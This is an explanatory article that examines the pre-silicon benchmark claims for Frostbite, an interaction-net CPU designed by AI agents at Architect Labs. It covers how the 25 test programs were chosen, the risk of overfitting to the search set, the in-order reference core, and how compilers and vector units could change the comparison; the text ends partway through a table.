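# Pre-silicon benchmark results for Architect Labs' Frostbite CPU

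## What Frostbite is and what was measured

Frostbite is a design for a general-purpose CPU. AI agents run by Architect Labs, a Palo Alto startup, produced its architecture, circuits and layout. The company announced the design on 18 November 2026 in *Introducing Frostbite*. Across 25 programs, Frostbite averaged 4.59 times the performance per watt and 8.77 times the performance per area of a conventional core. No factory has made the chip yet, so both figures are pre-silicon, meaning they come from models and design files.

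Ebrahim Hussain and Aaditya Subedi met at Stanford and dropped out to found Architect Labs. Hussain had worked on custom chips at Apple and Tesla, and Subedi had worked at Harvard on verifying code with AI. The investment firm Kindred Ventures led the company's $24M seed round (StorageNewsletter, *Architect Labs Raises $24M Seed to Democratize Custom Chip Design*). The company's business is designing chips for customers who bring a workload, so Frostbite is as much a demonstration of the design system as a processor.

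In an earlier project, Redwood, the agents started from a given architecture and built an inference accelerator, a chip that runs trained AI models. For Frostbite, they also had to find the architecture. People still chose the test programs, and so decided what the chip should be good at. The agents then read research papers, compared ideas in small Python models and wrote a 141-page specification. After they produced their first RTL (register-transfer level, the code that describes a circuit's behaviour clock cycle by clock cycle), many of the specification's numbers turned out to be physically impossible and the team deleted it, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tried each one on a fast software model of the whole chip. Faisal reported in *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch*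 (2026) that the company considered 58 design ideas and kept 37. The end product is a GDS file, the layout from which a factory would make the chip's masks.

### How a conventional CPU finds out what depends on what

A compiler turns a program into a list of instructions, but the list does not mark which instructions need each other's results. For example, in the sequence a = b + c, d = a × 2, e = f + g, the second instruction has to wait for the first, but the third could run at any time. To find these dependencies, circuits in the core have to compare each instruction's inputs with the outputs of earlier instructions. This is harder for memory, because when one instruction writes to an address and a later one reads from an address, the core often cannot determine whether the two addresses are the same until just before it needs them. Architect Labs describes the result as hardware that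 assumes the worst case and rediscovers the real dependencies while the program runs.

Designers handle this in two broad ways. An in-order core starts instructions in the order the program lists them, so when one lacks an input, everything behind it waits, including instructions that are ready. An out-of-order core holds a window of waiting instructions, starts any whose inputs have arrived, and then puts the results back into the original order. This recovers much of the lost time, but it requires a large set of buffers and comparison circuits, which take up area and draw power even when few instructions can run in parallel.

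Programs expect every core on a chip to see the same memory, but each core keeps private copies of recently used data in its caches. When one core changes a value, the hardware follows a coherence protocol to update or invalidate the other cores' copies. Architect Labs argues that these protocols, along with the deep caches around them, use chip area and power and scale poorly.

*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the core Frostbite was compared with is in-order. That core has little out-of-order machinery to begin with, so leaving such machinery out of Frostbite cannot explain much of its headline 4.59-fold lead.

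### Interaction nets

Frostbite avoids the search for dependencies by running programs as interaction nets, which keep the dependencies. This model of computation dates from Yves Lafont's *Interaction Nets* (1990). A program is a graph, and running it means rewriting the graph until nothing is left to rewrite.

Each node of the graph (called an agent in the literature, but unrelated to AI agents) carries a symbol, such as "add" or "zero", that determines how many ports it has. A port is a point where one wire can attach. Each node has one principal port, and any others are auxiliary ports. Two nodes whose principal ports are wired together form an active pair, and only active pairs can change. A rule for the pair's symbols replaces both nodes with a small piece of new graph, attached to the wires that led to the old pair. Each such rewrite is called an interaction. When no active pairs are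 left, the net is in normal form and the computation is over.

Addition shows how this works. Gimenez and Obwaller represent whole numbers with two symbols, "zero" and "succ" (for successor, meaning "one more than"), so that 1 is a succ attached to a zero and 2 is a succ attached to a succ attached to a zero. An "add" node has its principal port towards the first number, and its two auxiliary ports lead to the second number and to the place where the result should go. Two rules are enough:

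- When add meets zero, both vanish and a plain wire joins the second number to the result, because 0 + y = y.
- When add meets succ, the succ moves to the result side and the add goes on to face whatever stood behind it, because (x + 1) + y = (x + y) + 1.

*Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* (2014) works through the sum 1 + (0 + 1), which takes three interactions. At the start there are two active pairs. The outer add faces the succ of the number 1, and the inner add faces a zero. Rewriting the outer pair moves the succ to the result and brings the outer add up against the zero that was behind it. That makes a new active pair, and its rewrite has to come second because the pair did not exist before. The inner addition is a single interaction that can happen before, between or alongside the other two. Three interactions therefore need only two steps if two of them run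 at once. (Practical systems store whole numbers in single nodes; counting in succs only makes the rewriting visible.)

The order of rewriting doesn't affect the answer. Each node has one principal port, which takes one wire, so no node can belong to two active pairs at once. Rewriting a pair removes only its own two nodes and leaves every other active pair intact. Each pair of symbols also has at most one rule, so there is never a choice about what a pair turns into. Suppose a net c has two active pairs, and rewriting the first gives c₁ while rewriting the second gives c₂. Rewriting the remaining pair in either c₁ or c₂ gives the same net c′. *A better model of computation for digital physics?* (2017) defines strong confluence, or the one-step diamond property, in this way.

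*An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (2015) describes all the ways of running a net as the same interactions in different orders. A program that finishes therefore performs a fixed number of interactions on a given input, however many processors share the work.

The same port rule gives every value a single owner. A value is a piece of the net, and one wire leads to it, so only the node at the other end of that wire can use it. In a conventional program, several functions may hold the address of one variable, and any of them may change it while the others are reading it. This can't happen in a net, so the hardware has no shared state to guard. A program that uses a value twice must include a copying node, and one that no longer uses it must attach an erasing node. Both are ordinary nodes with ordinary rules. A copying node can act on another node only through that node's principal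 port, so it can never copy a pair that is still waiting for its rewrite. *An Implementation of Nested Pattern Matching in Interaction Nets* (2010) lists this as an advantage of the model, since no pending work gets done twice.

This simple model is powerful enough for a general-purpose processor. Lafont (1997), in *Interaction Combinators*, proved that a system with only three symbols and six rules is a universal model of distributed computation. Universality does not guarantee efficiency, though. Each interaction takes work, which *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* breaks down into building the replacement, connecting it to the rest of the net and freeing the two old nodes. Copying also takes interactions, where a conventional program would simply read the same address again. Parallelism cannot shorten a long calculation in which each result feeds the next. *Towards a GPU-based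 implementation of interaction nets* reports that some nets have hundreds of thousands of active pairs at the same moment, while others are inherently sequential.

### Five queens

Architect Labs illustrates the idea with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. A C++ program searches a tree of partial placements one candidate at a time, backtracking whenever two queens attack each other. The interaction net for the same search takes 3,183 interactions. Its critical path, the longest chain in which each interaction has to wait for the one before, is 262 steps long. On average, about twelve interactions are therefore ready at each step (3,183 / 262 ≈ 12.1).

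The two numbers also limit how much extra hardware can help. If each unit performs one interaction per step, one unit needs 3,183 steps. Four units need at least 3,183 / 4, or 796, and at most (3,183 − 262) / 4 + 262, or 992, if no unit sits idle while a pair is ready. The speed-up is therefore between 3.2 and 4. Beyond about twelve units, the critical path sets the lower limit, which stays at 262 steps however many units are added. These figures leave out the time needed to move data between units.

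The program ran in parallel without threads or locks, both notorious sources of bugs. However, TechSpot noted that programs for x86 or Arm processors will not run on Frostbite. Programmers instead write in Vine, a language from the Cambridge startup Tendrils Compute that resembles Rust and compiles to interaction nets. The example also provides little evidence about speed. An interaction is a different amount of work from a C++ instruction, and a conventional core can run more than one instruction per cycle, so the 262 steps on one side can't be compared directly with steps on the other.

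### Tiles and quads

The chip consists of small processing units called tiles, which carry out the interactions. Architect Labs benchmarked a quad, which is a group of four tiles and four nodes of level-3 cache. If each tile handled one interaction at a time, a quad could use only part of the twelvefold parallelism in the five-queens net.

One node owns each value and each rewrite touches only its own neighbourhood, so data can sit in small local memories beside the tile that works on it. Architect Labs expects most of the savings in area and power to come from this local memory and from having no out-of-order machinery. An in-order core also lacks that machinery, so savings over one would have to come more from the memory. The memory is only partly local, since a quad still has its level-3 cache.

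Parallel work is spread unevenly across tiles. A search, for example, starts at a single root, spreads out and narrows again, leaving some tiles idle while others have a queue. In Frostbite, an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour, and powers down if no neighbour has any to spare. According to TechSpot, nobody asked for this feature; it emerged during the agents' design work. It affects the benchmarks because sharing work shortens the run, and powering down saves the power that idle tiles would otherwise draw, including those that a sequential program cannot use.

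### Performance per watt and performance per area

Both headline measures divide speed by something the chip designer has to pay for. Let a program take time t on a processor that draws average power P and occupies area A. The speed is 1/t, the number of runs per second. Then

performance per watt = 1 / (t × P)

performance per area = 1 / (t × A)

Power multiplied by time is energy, so performance per watt for a fixed program is the inverse of the energy used in one run. A ratio of 4.59 means that Frostbite uses about 22% (1/4.59) of the reference core's energy. The ratio is a geometric mean, the 25th root of the product of the ratios for the 25 programs. It describes a typical program in the set, and the total energy for running all 25 could be higher or lower than 22% of the reference core's.

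The ratio does not measure speed. Frostbite would score 4.59 if it ran a program as fast as the reference core on 22% of the power, twice as fast on 44%, or half as fast on 11%. The program would use the same amount of battery energy in all three cases, but the user would wait longer in some than in others. The measure also tends to favour slower designs, because a chip that runs at a lower clock speed can usually run at a lower voltage, which cuts the energy of each operation. An energy comparison is therefore most informative when the speeds appear next to it.

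Performance per area has the same ambiguity. A ratio of 8.77 would mean that Frostbite takes up about 11% of the reference core's area if the two are equally fast, but less than 6% if Frostbite is half as fast. Area matters because chip factories charge by the wafer, and more processors fit on each wafer if they are smaller.

Dividing one headline ratio by the other (8.77 / 4.59 = 1.91) cancels out speed and leaves power per unit of area. Averaged over the 25 programs, Frostbite draws nearly twice as much power per square millimetre as the reference core, because the design saves more area than power. A large chip packed with many quads would therefore have more heat to remove from each square millimetre than one packed equally tightly with reference cores.

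## The 25 test programs

Both headline ratios are averages over 25 programs, so they depend on which programs Architect Labs picked. The company sorted the programs into five groups by the structure of their work: many independent pieces at once, rounds of parallel work, long sequential chains, branches that depend on the data, and recursion. Interaction nets expose independent work to the hardware, so Frostbite should benefit most from programs with plenty of it.

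Programs from the same field can belong to different groups. ChaCha20 and SHA-256 both come from cryptography. ChaCha20 encrypts data with a stream of scrambled blocks, and it belongs to the parallel group because a processor can compute any block without the others. SHA-256, which produces a short fingerprint of a message, is sequential because the calculation for each block uses the result from the previous one.

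Most programs fall between these two. A fast Fourier transform (FFT) of 1,024 points has ten rounds. Each round contains 512 small calculations that can run at the same time, but no round can finish before the previous one. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts the halves independently and merges them. With 1,024 items it needs about 10,000 steps, and about 2,000 of them must run one after another because a simple final merge goes through the whole list one item at a time. So on average, about five steps can run at once.

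The table lists all 25 programs. The agents could tune the design on the search programs, while the company kept the held-out programs back until the final evaluation. Three programs are based on SPLASH-2, a 1990s benchmark suite for shared-memory parallel computers, but run at 1/64 of its usual size.

| Group | Program | What it computes | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | GEMM | Product of two matrices | Search |
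| Parallel | ChaCha20 | Encryption of a stream of data | Search |
| Parallel | SpMV | Product of a mostly empty matrix and a vector | Search |
| Parallel | Conv2D | Image filtering with a small sliding grid of weights | Held-out |
| Parallel | Radix sort (1/64 of SPLASH-2 size) | Sorting of numbers digit by digit | Held-out |
| Parallel | PCA | Directions in which a data set varies most | Held-out, added later |
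| Staged | FFT (1/64 of SPLASH-2 size) | Frequencies that make up a signal | Search |
| Staged | Binomial | Probably the price of a financial option, worked back from its expiry date | Search |
| Staged | LCS | Longest common subsequence of two strings | Held-out |
| Staged | BFS | Search of a graph outwards from a starting node | Held-out |
| Staged | K-means | Division of data points into clusters | Held-out |
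| Staged | LU solve (1/64 of SPLASH-2 size) | Solution of a system of linear equations | Held-out, added later |
| Staged | FEA | Finite element analysis, such as the stresses in an object divided into small pieces | Held-out, added later |
| Sequential | Biquad | Filtering of a signal, such as audio, sample by sample | Search |
| Sequential | SHA-256 | Fingerprint of a message | Search |
| Sequential | Huffman | Compression code with shorter codes for common symbols | Held-out |
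| Sequential | Kalman filter | Running estimate of a changing quantity from noisy measurements | Held-out, added later |
| Branching | JSON | Parsing of a common text format for data | Search |
| Branching | Random forest | Classification by a vote among decision trees | Held-out |
| Branching | LZ4 | Decompression of data | Held-out, added later |
| Recursive | Merge sort | Sorting by splitting and merging | Search |
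| Recursive | N-queens | Placement of queens that do not attack each other | Search |
| Recursive | Quicksort | Sorting around a chosen value | Held-out |
| Recursive | K-d tree | Tree that organises points in space | Held-out |
| Recursive | Fib | Fibonacci numbers | Held-out |

The text description of the company's chart lists "emeans", which is almost certainly a typing error for k-means. No well-known algorithm is called emeans, and k-means fits the staged group because each round assigns every point to the nearest cluster centre, which can happen in parallel, and then has to recompute the centres before the next round can start.

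Every program counts equally in the headline averages, so groups with more programs carry more weight. The parallel, staged and recursive groups, which usually have work to share out, contain 18 of the 25 programs. The sequential and branching groups contain the other seven and carry 28% of the weight, compared with 40% if each group counted equally. Compilers and interpreters, which make many decisions that depend on the data, resemble those seven programs more than the other 18.

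### The search set and the held-out set

The agents could run the ten search programs as often as they liked while they tried out their 58 ideas, 37 of which they kept. This kind of search can overfit by finding changes that help these programs and little else. If a change improved matrix multiplication by 30% and did nothing for the other nine programs, the geometric mean over the ten would rise by 2.7% (1.3 to the power of 1/10), so the change would look worth keeping. If each of the 37 changes improved just one program by 30%, the average on the search set would rise 2.6-fold, but programs outside the set might gain nothing. The agents could also rewrite the compiler, which gave them another way to fit the design to particular programs.

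The held-out set makes such overfitting visible, because an improvement that depends on a quirk of a search program is unlikely to carry over to 15 programs that played no part in the tuning. TechSpot reported that Frostbite's lead in performance per watt was smaller on the held-out programs, at 3.83-fold, than on the search set, at 6.02-fold. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because the sets have different mixes of programs. Parallel programs make up 30% of the search set and 20% of the held-out set, while staged programs make up 20% and 33%, respectively.

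The same people chose both sets of programs from the same five groups, so the held-out set cannot correct for their preferences. Several held-out programs also closely resemble one in the search set. Quicksort and merge sort both split a list and sort the parts. Convolution and matrix multiplication both consist of long runs of multiplying and adding. A Kalman filter, like a biquad filter, updates a small stored state with each new sample. A design that does well on one program in a pair will probably do well on the other. The held-out score is therefore good evidence about other small programs of these kinds, but much weaker evidence about databases or compilers, which appear in neither set.

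The agents may also have had some idea which programs to expect. Language models learn from text that contains many textbook algorithms and benchmark suites, and quicksort or Fibonacci numbers would be natural guesses for a CPU test. But guessing a program is much less useful than measuring every change against it.

The protection also works only once. If designers revise the chip after seeing the held-out scores, they have begun to tune on those programs too. A fair test of a second version of Frostbite would need new programs.

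### Five later additions

Architect Labs describes the 25 workloads as "initially chosen" in the abstract of its post, but explains further down that it added five of them later: the Kalman filter, PCA, finite element analysis, the LU solve and LZ4 decompression. The initial list therefore had 20 programs, split evenly between the two sets.

The timing matters because people who already know how a design behaves can pick programs that suit it, even unintentionally. If the five programs were chosen before anyone had seen how the design behaved, their late addition is harmless. Architect Labs calls them more practical workloads, and a Kalman filter or a decompressor is indeed closer to what a customer would run than a Fibonacci program is. But four of the five are numerical programs built largely from matrix arithmetic, so they add less variety than a reader might expect from their names.

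These five programs could have only a modest effect on the headline figure. If they had scored twice as high as the other 20, they would have raised the 25-program average by about 15% (2 to the power of 5/25). They would have raised the held-out average by more, about 26%, because they make up a third of that set.

### Smaller data

Architect Labs reduced the problem sizes of the FFT, radix sort and LU programs because the regular SPLASH-2 sizes were unsuitable for exploratory work, in which agents test many changes and need each run to finish quickly. But reducing a problem's size can change what the program tests, because it changes where the data sit in the memory hierarchy.

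An LU program solves linear equations by splitting a matrix into two triangular ones. At eight bytes per number, a 512 by 512 matrix occupies 2 MiB, while a 64 by 64 matrix, which has 64 times fewer numbers, occupies 32 KiB. *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU®2026 on AMD EPYC™ 9755 Processor* (Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that each core of this server processor has a 48 KiB first-level data cache and a private 1 MiB second-level cache. The smaller matrix fits in the first-level cache, but the larger one overflows both caches and has to sit partly in the third-level cache, which eight cores share.

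An example with invented energy figures shows why this affects a comparison. Suppose a program sweeps through the matrix repeatedly. Each read from the nearest memory uses 1 unit of energy, and each fetch from more distant memory uses another 10 units and brings in eight numbers. If the matrix is too big for the nearest memory, eight reads use 8 + 10 = 18 units, or 2.25 units each. If it fits, each read after the first sweep uses 1 unit.

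Suppose two processors use the same number of units to access memory, but a conventional core uses 4 units to handle each operation and a leaner design uses 1. With the small matrix, the totals are 5 and 2 units, so the leaner design is 2.5 times as efficient. With the large matrix, both use an extra 1.25 units to fetch distant data, which raises the totals to 6.25 and 3.25. The leaner design still saves 3 units, but that is a smaller share of the total, so it is only 1.9 times as efficient.

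Larger data could also help Frostbite. An in-order core often stops when data are slow to arrive, and it draws power while it waits. In the meantime, a tile could in principle work on other active pairs if any are ready. The result also depends on how much local memory each processor has and how compactly it stores the data. A net may need more room for the same matrix because it stores the wires between nodes as well as the numbers, so it could overflow its local memory at a size that still fits in a conventional cache.

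Splitting an n-by-n matrix takes about ⅔n³ arithmetic operations, so the smaller matrix needs about 175,000 operations instead of about 90 million. The work falls 512-fold while the data falls only 64-fold, leaving about 43 operations per number instead of 341. The overhead of loading the data and starting the program therefore matters more.

SPEC, the non-profit behind the most widely used CPU benchmarks, lists both problems among common benchmarking mistakes. Setup time can dominate a measurement, and small changes to a well-known benchmark can make its results incomparable with others. Frostbite's results on these three programs therefore cannot be compared with published SPLASH-2 results, even though the algorithms are the same. They can still be compared with results from a reference core running the same reduced programs.

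### How the list differs from SPEC CPU

Twenty-five programs is a broad test for a processor designed by AI, though the standard for established processors is much higher. For VerCore, a simpler core that an AI agent designed earlier in 2026, TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports a score on a single small benchmark, CoreMark.

SPEC CPU 2026, the latest version of SPEC's suite, contains 52 benchmarks made from 38 applications. A committee that includes AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia selected them from more than 70 candidates (SPEC, 2026). The members compete, so each has a reason to object to a program that favours a rival. Tom's Hardware reported that the committee avoided the AV1 and Opus media formats to prevent accusations of bias. Architect Labs chose its own programs, as chip designers usually do for internal tests.

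Like Frostbite's list, SPEC CPU covers data compression, finite elements and graph search, but mostly within complete applications. Its version of the GCC compiler has about 3.8 million lines of source code, and its Python interpreter has about 750,000. A few of its benchmarks are short, including a fluid simulation of about 1,000 lines. SPEC recommends programs derived from real applications over collections of low-level operations, because it is hard to know whether such a collection is representative. Frostbite's list consists mainly of low-level operations, with some practical additions.

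SPEC's benchmarks also run longer and use more memory. Typical runs take 3 to 60 minutes, according to Kashyap and colleagues, and the memory requirement for the suites that measure the speed of a single job rose from 16 GB to 64 GB in the 2026 version. SPEC supplies smaller inputs, but official scores come only from the largest, which would be impractical for a processor that exists only as a design. A three-minute run at 2.7 GHz takes nearly 500 billion clock cycles, and a simulator that runs 10,000 cycles a second would need about a year and a half to complete it.

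Large programs reveal slowdowns that small ones can hide. On the AMD processor, Kashyap and colleagues measured how often the core missed a chance to do work because it was waiting for memory. In an electromagnetics benchmark, it lost 54% of its opportunities this way when one copy ran alone and 87.5% when 512 copies ran at once. In the GCC benchmark, it lost 36% because instructions did not arrive fast enough. A short sorting or filtering program can keep its code and data close to the processor, so it hardly tests for either problem.

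Frostbite's list includes no networking, graphics or input/output workloads. This is normal for CPU benchmarks, and SPEC CPU is not intended to stress those areas either.

Running SPEC CPU on Frostbite would require translating millions of lines of C, C++ and Fortran into Vine, the language Frostbite's programs are written in, or building a compiler that turns those languages into efficient interaction nets. Translation can also change what a benchmark measures. According to Tom's Hardware, SPEC rejected two AI programs, llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, because restricting them to portable C++ made them behave very differently from the versions people use. Even a successful translation would not yield an official efficiency score before the chip is manufactured, because SPEC allows clearly marked estimates of speed but not of energy.

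## The core used for comparison

Each headline ratio also depends on the processor Frostbite was compared with. Architect Labs chose a single conventional core, a dual-issue, in-order design that occupies 0.895 square millimetres. The core is silicon-proven, meaning that manufactured chips already contain it. Faisal reported that the company cites legal reasons for not naming the core. This may be because licences for processor designs and chip-design software often restrict publishing benchmark results.

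The comparison core already exists in hardware, so anyone who knew its name could in principle buy a chip containing it, run the same 25 programs and measure the time and energy. Without the name, outsiders cannot check that half of the comparison. They would also need to know the exact chip, because one core design can perform very differently in different products. *Inside SiFive's P550 Microarchitecture* makes this point about a small out-of-order core, which Chips and Cheese tested at 1.4 GHz in a chip with 4 MB of shared cache.

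### Superscalar and in-order

Architect Labs describes the rival core as "a modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU", while press reports call it an in-order core. Both descriptions are correct, because a superscalar core can start more than one instruction per clock cycle, and an in-order core is one that starts instructions in program order. For example, a dual-issue in-order core starts the next two instructions together if their inputs are ready and the second doesn't need the first's result. Otherwise it starts only the first, or waits if the first isn't ready.

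The Spanish firm Semidynamics sells two cores, Avispado and Atrevido, that can each start two instructions per cycle. TechInsights' *Semidynamics Goes Four Ways* describes Avispado as in-order and Atrevido as out-of-order.

Readers are likely to take "modern superscalar CPU" to mean a laptop or server processor, which has far larger cores than the one used for comparison. The widest cores on the market, including Nvidia's Olympus and Arm's C1-Ultra, take in ten instructions per cycle, according to the chip-analysis site xpu.pub. NextSilicon's Arbel, a server processor of the same width, can track 480 unfinished instructions at once (NextSilicon's *Server-Class RISC-V*).

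The benchmark uses a single core, and a core running alone has no other core's cache to stay consistent with. The results therefore also provide little evidence of how much Frostbite saves by avoiding coherence protocols.

### A slow load on each kind of core

Consider six instructions, in the order in which a program lists them:

1. load a from memory
2. b = a + 1
3. c = x × y
4. d = c + z
5. load e from memory
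6. f = e + d

Suppose that a load takes 20 cycles, everything else takes one, and both cores can start two instructions per cycle.

| Cycle | In-order core starts | Out-of-order core starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | load a | load a, c = x × y |
| 2 | nothing | d = c + z, load e |
| 3–20 | nothing | nothing |
| 21 | b = a + 1, c = x × y | b = a + 1 |
| 22 | d = c + z, load e | f = e + d |
| 23–41 | nothing | finished |
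| 42 | f = e + d | finished |

The in-order core stalls at the second instruction, which needs `a`. The multiplication behind it is ready but has to wait. So does the second load, so the core has two long waits in a row. The out-of-order core skips past the blocked instruction and starts the second load in cycle 2, so the two waits overlap and it finishes in 22 cycles instead of 42. It gets `c` and `d` early but holds them in a buffer until `b` is ready, so that the results still take effect in the listed order.

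A small in-order core lacks this machinery, so it switches fewer circuits per instruction. It also usually runs at a lower clock speed and voltage, so it tends to use less energy per task but take longer. Phone chips use such cores for light background work, and TechSpot likened the reference core to these phone cores.

A core also uses energy while it waits, because its transistors leak current and parts of it keep running. In the example, the out-of-order core is 1.9 times as fast (42/22), so it uses less energy overall if it draws less than 1.9 times the power.

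Real cores can come close to this break-even point. Fu (2025) compared cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set, built in the same 22-nanometre process and within the same surrounding chip. The simplest was CVA6, which is in-order and starts one instruction per cycle. CVA6S+, a superscalar in-order version, took up 6% more area than CVA6 and completed 34.4% more instructions per cycle. The out-of-order C910 took up 75% more area than CVA6 and completed 119.5% more instructions per cycle. Compared with CVA6S+, the C910 therefore completed 63% more instructions per cycle in 65% more area.

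CVA6S+ had the best performance per area, but the C910 was highly competitive in performance per watt. Fu concluded that this challenges the common belief that out-of-order execution inherently requires a lot of energy and area. The result may not extend to ten-wide server cores, which are far larger than the C910. Still, a reader who knows only that Frostbite's reference core was in-order can't tell whether it was easy or hard to beat on efficiency.

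### Four tiles against one core

The company compared a four-tile quad with a single reference core because the two are similar in area. The quad occupies 0.792 square millimetres, 12% less than the core's 0.895.

Matching by area makes sense because a tile and a core are different kinds of unit, so comparing them by count would be arbitrary. Customers pay for silicon, however the designer divides it up. Using similar areas also largely avoids favouring the smaller unit on performance per area. By a rule of thumb named after Intel's Fred Pollack, a core's speed grows with the square root of its area, so doubling the area makes it only 1.4 times as fast and cuts its performance per area by 29%.

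The match depends on what each area figure includes. Caches can take up a large part of a small core's area. The quad's figure includes its level-3 cache, so a fair figure for the reference core would include the caches its programs relied on.

If the company used these two areas to calculate its 8.77-fold lead in performance per area, the quad is on average about 7.8 times as fast as the reference core (8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895). Dividing that speedup by the 4.59-fold lead in performance per watt implies that the quad draws about 1.7 times as much power. It would still use less energy for the same work because it finishes much sooner.

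The comparison sets four tiles, which can share a program, against a single reference core. Adding more reference cores would close the gap in speed but not in the headline measures, which divide speed by area and by power. Eight reference cores sharing a perfectly parallel program would slightly outrun the four tiles, but they would take up nine times the area and draw 4.7 times the power. Identical copies add area and power along with speed, so they don't improve either measure, apart from any savings on parts they can share.

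Parallel code could still help the conventional design in two ways. First, it could run on more cores at a lower clock speed. Two cores at half the clock speed do as much work per second as one at full speed. If the slower clock allows the voltage to drop from 0.9 to 0.7 volts, the energy per operation falls by about 40%, because it varies roughly with the square of the voltage. Frostbite's lead in performance per watt would then shrink from 4.59 to about 2.8. But the second core doubles the conventional design's area, so Frostbite's lead in performance per area would double to 17.5.

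The other way is to use smaller cores. Under Pollack's rule, four cores of a quarter the size would each be half as fast, and together they would be twice as fast as the original on perfectly parallel code. Frostbite's lead in performance per area would halve to about 4.4. But the rule breaks down for very small cores. Going from CVA6S+ to the simpler CVA6 saves only 6% of the area and loses 26% of the work per cycle. If the reference core is already near that size, splitting its area into smaller cores would gain little.

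Comparing Frostbite with several small cores would help show how much of its lead comes from parallel execution, which conventional multicore chips can also do, and how much comes from interaction nets and the hardware built for them. Additional cores could make a large difference on matrix multiplication but would make none on a sequential program such as SHA-256, for which the single-core comparison is already the right one.

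The three SPLASH-2 programs would be easy to test on multiple cores because the originals already run in parallel, but a fair test would need larger inputs. Starting and synchronizing threads takes time, and the reduced LU program does only about 175,000 arithmetic operations, so this overhead could take up a large share of its running time.

Parallel code also takes less effort to write for Frostbite than for a conventional CPU, which neither ratio measures. Tendrils Compute demonstrated nested loops in Vine that exposed an average of 274 simultaneous steps over lists of 200 items, and 2,739 over lists ten times as long, with no change to the code (Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026)). A quad could use only a small part of that parallelism, but a programmer would not have to divide the work by hand.

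### The software on each side

Vine has most of the features of an ordinary language, including floating-point numbers, text strings and if-else statements. Its compiler translates programs into Ivy, a low-level language for interaction nets (InfoQ, 2025). On a conventional computer, software called the IVM runs Ivy programs. According to Vine's *IVM Overview*, the IVM starts with a single active pair, which joins the main program to a value representing input and output. Rewriting that pair builds the main program's net, which creates more active pairs, and the IVM keeps rewriting them. Frostbite's tiles do this rewriting in hardware.

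Neither TechSpot nor Faisal reports what language the reference core's programs were written in, how they were compiled or whether they used vector instructions. C or C++ is the most likely language, since SPLASH-2 is written in C and the company's five-queens illustration compares a C++ program with the interaction net.

The programming language could affect the result more than anything else on the reference side. If the reference core had run Vine programs through the IVM, it would have spent many instructions on each interaction. The ratio would then measure how much faster hardware rewrites nets than software does, and would be weak evidence of how Frostbite compares with a conventional core running conventional code.

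Compiler settings matter especially for an in-order core, because the compiler can do some of the reordering that the hardware cannot. In the six-instruction example, it could move the multiplication and the second load ahead of b = a + 1:

1. load a from memory
2. c = x × y
3. load e from memory
4. d = c + z
5. b = a + 1
6. f = e + d

The in-order core now starts the first two instructions in cycle 1 and the next two in cycle 2. It finishes in 22 cycles, as fast as the out-of-order core. A compiler cannot always do this, because it may be unable to determine which loads will be slow or whether an earlier instruction will change the value that a load reads. With optimisation switched off, compilers typically skip this step, and they also tend to move variables to and from memory after every statement. If better settings doubled the reference core's speed at the same power, Frostbite's 4.59-fold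 lead would fall to 2.3-fold.

Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. *A Tiny Compiler for Data-Parallel Kernels* (Healey, 2026) shows how a compiler can introduce them, using a loop that multiplies each sample of a sound recording by a volume setting. The compiler groups the samples, say four at a time, and replaces four multiplications with a single vector multiplication that has four "lanes", one for each sample. If the last group is incomplete, the compiler switches off the unused lanes. Ideally, the speed-up equals the number of lanes, but memory access often reduces it.

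Several of the 25 programs suit vector instructions, including matrix multiplication, image filtering, PCA, k-means, finite element analysis and ChaCha20. If four-lane instructions made the reference core four times as efficient on those six and changed nothing else, its average efficiency would rise by about 40% (4^(6/25) ≈ 1.40), and Frostbite's average lead would drop from 4.59 to 3.3. That drop is close to the most that four lanes could cause on six programs, because vector instructions draw more power than ordinary ones.

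The area comparison also depends on whether the reference core has a vector unit. Semidynamics, for example, offers one as an option on both of its two-issue cores. If the reference core has a vector unit that the programs didn't use, its 0.895 square millimetres include hardware that didn't contribute to its speed. If it has none, the comparison is fair to that core but less informative about the many processors that have one.

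Better compilers could also raise Frostbite's scores. Vine's developers still call the language experimental, and Nexithon Technologies reports that Nils Cremer of Tendrils acknowledges that established architectures have benefited from decades of optimisation by tens of thousands of engineers. However, the AI agents could adapt Frostbite's compiler to the ten search programs, an advantage that an off-the-shelf C compiler would not have had.

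### What this means for phones, laptops and servers

Frostbite's lead in performance per watt would halve to 2.3 times against a core twice as efficient as the reference core on the same programs, and double to 9.2 times against one half as efficient. A small core is easier to beat on speed but can be harder to beat on efficiency, because large cores usually give up some efficiency for speed. Frostbite's lead in performance per watt could therefore well be greater over a laptop core than over the small core used here.

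The comparison is most relevant to the small cores in phones and embedded devices. It suggests that a quad could run some small programs using much less energy than one such core, if the reference core ran well-optimised code and someone rewrites the programs in Vine. Frostbite cannot run the large stock of existing Arm software for phones, so a specialised device with a few fixed tasks would be a more natural first use.

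Speed matters more in laptops because a person is often waiting for a single task. To match a quad that is 7.8 times as fast as the reference core, a laptop core would need the same speedup. The benchmark doesn't show how close a real laptop core comes to that on these programs.

Server operators care about work per watt and per unit of area, but a server core differs from the reference core in almost every respect that affects these ratios. Arbel runs at 3.4 GHz and has three 256-bit vector units per core, which together can process 24 32-bit numbers at once. Those units could make it more efficient than a small core without them on matrix programs, but its large out-of-order machinery might make it less efficient on branching programs. Without results for such a core on the same 25 programs, it is uncertain whether Frostbite's average lead would grow or shrink.

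Tendrils, which is developing its own interaction-net processor, has not started with general server work either. Cremer's first targets are small, self-contained applications with irregular parallelism, such as optimisation, simulation and sparse-graph processing. Vector units and conventional threads handle irregular work less well than they handle matrix arithmetic, so these applications would suit a comparison of Frostbite with a larger core.

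## How speed, power and area were estimated

The headline ratios combine estimates of how long a program runs on each processor, how much power the processor draws and how much area it occupies. The estimates for Frostbite came from a series of increasingly detailed descriptions of the chip.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python models and first specification | Research papers and benchmarks | Rough estimates for a possible architecture | Whether real circuits can meet them |
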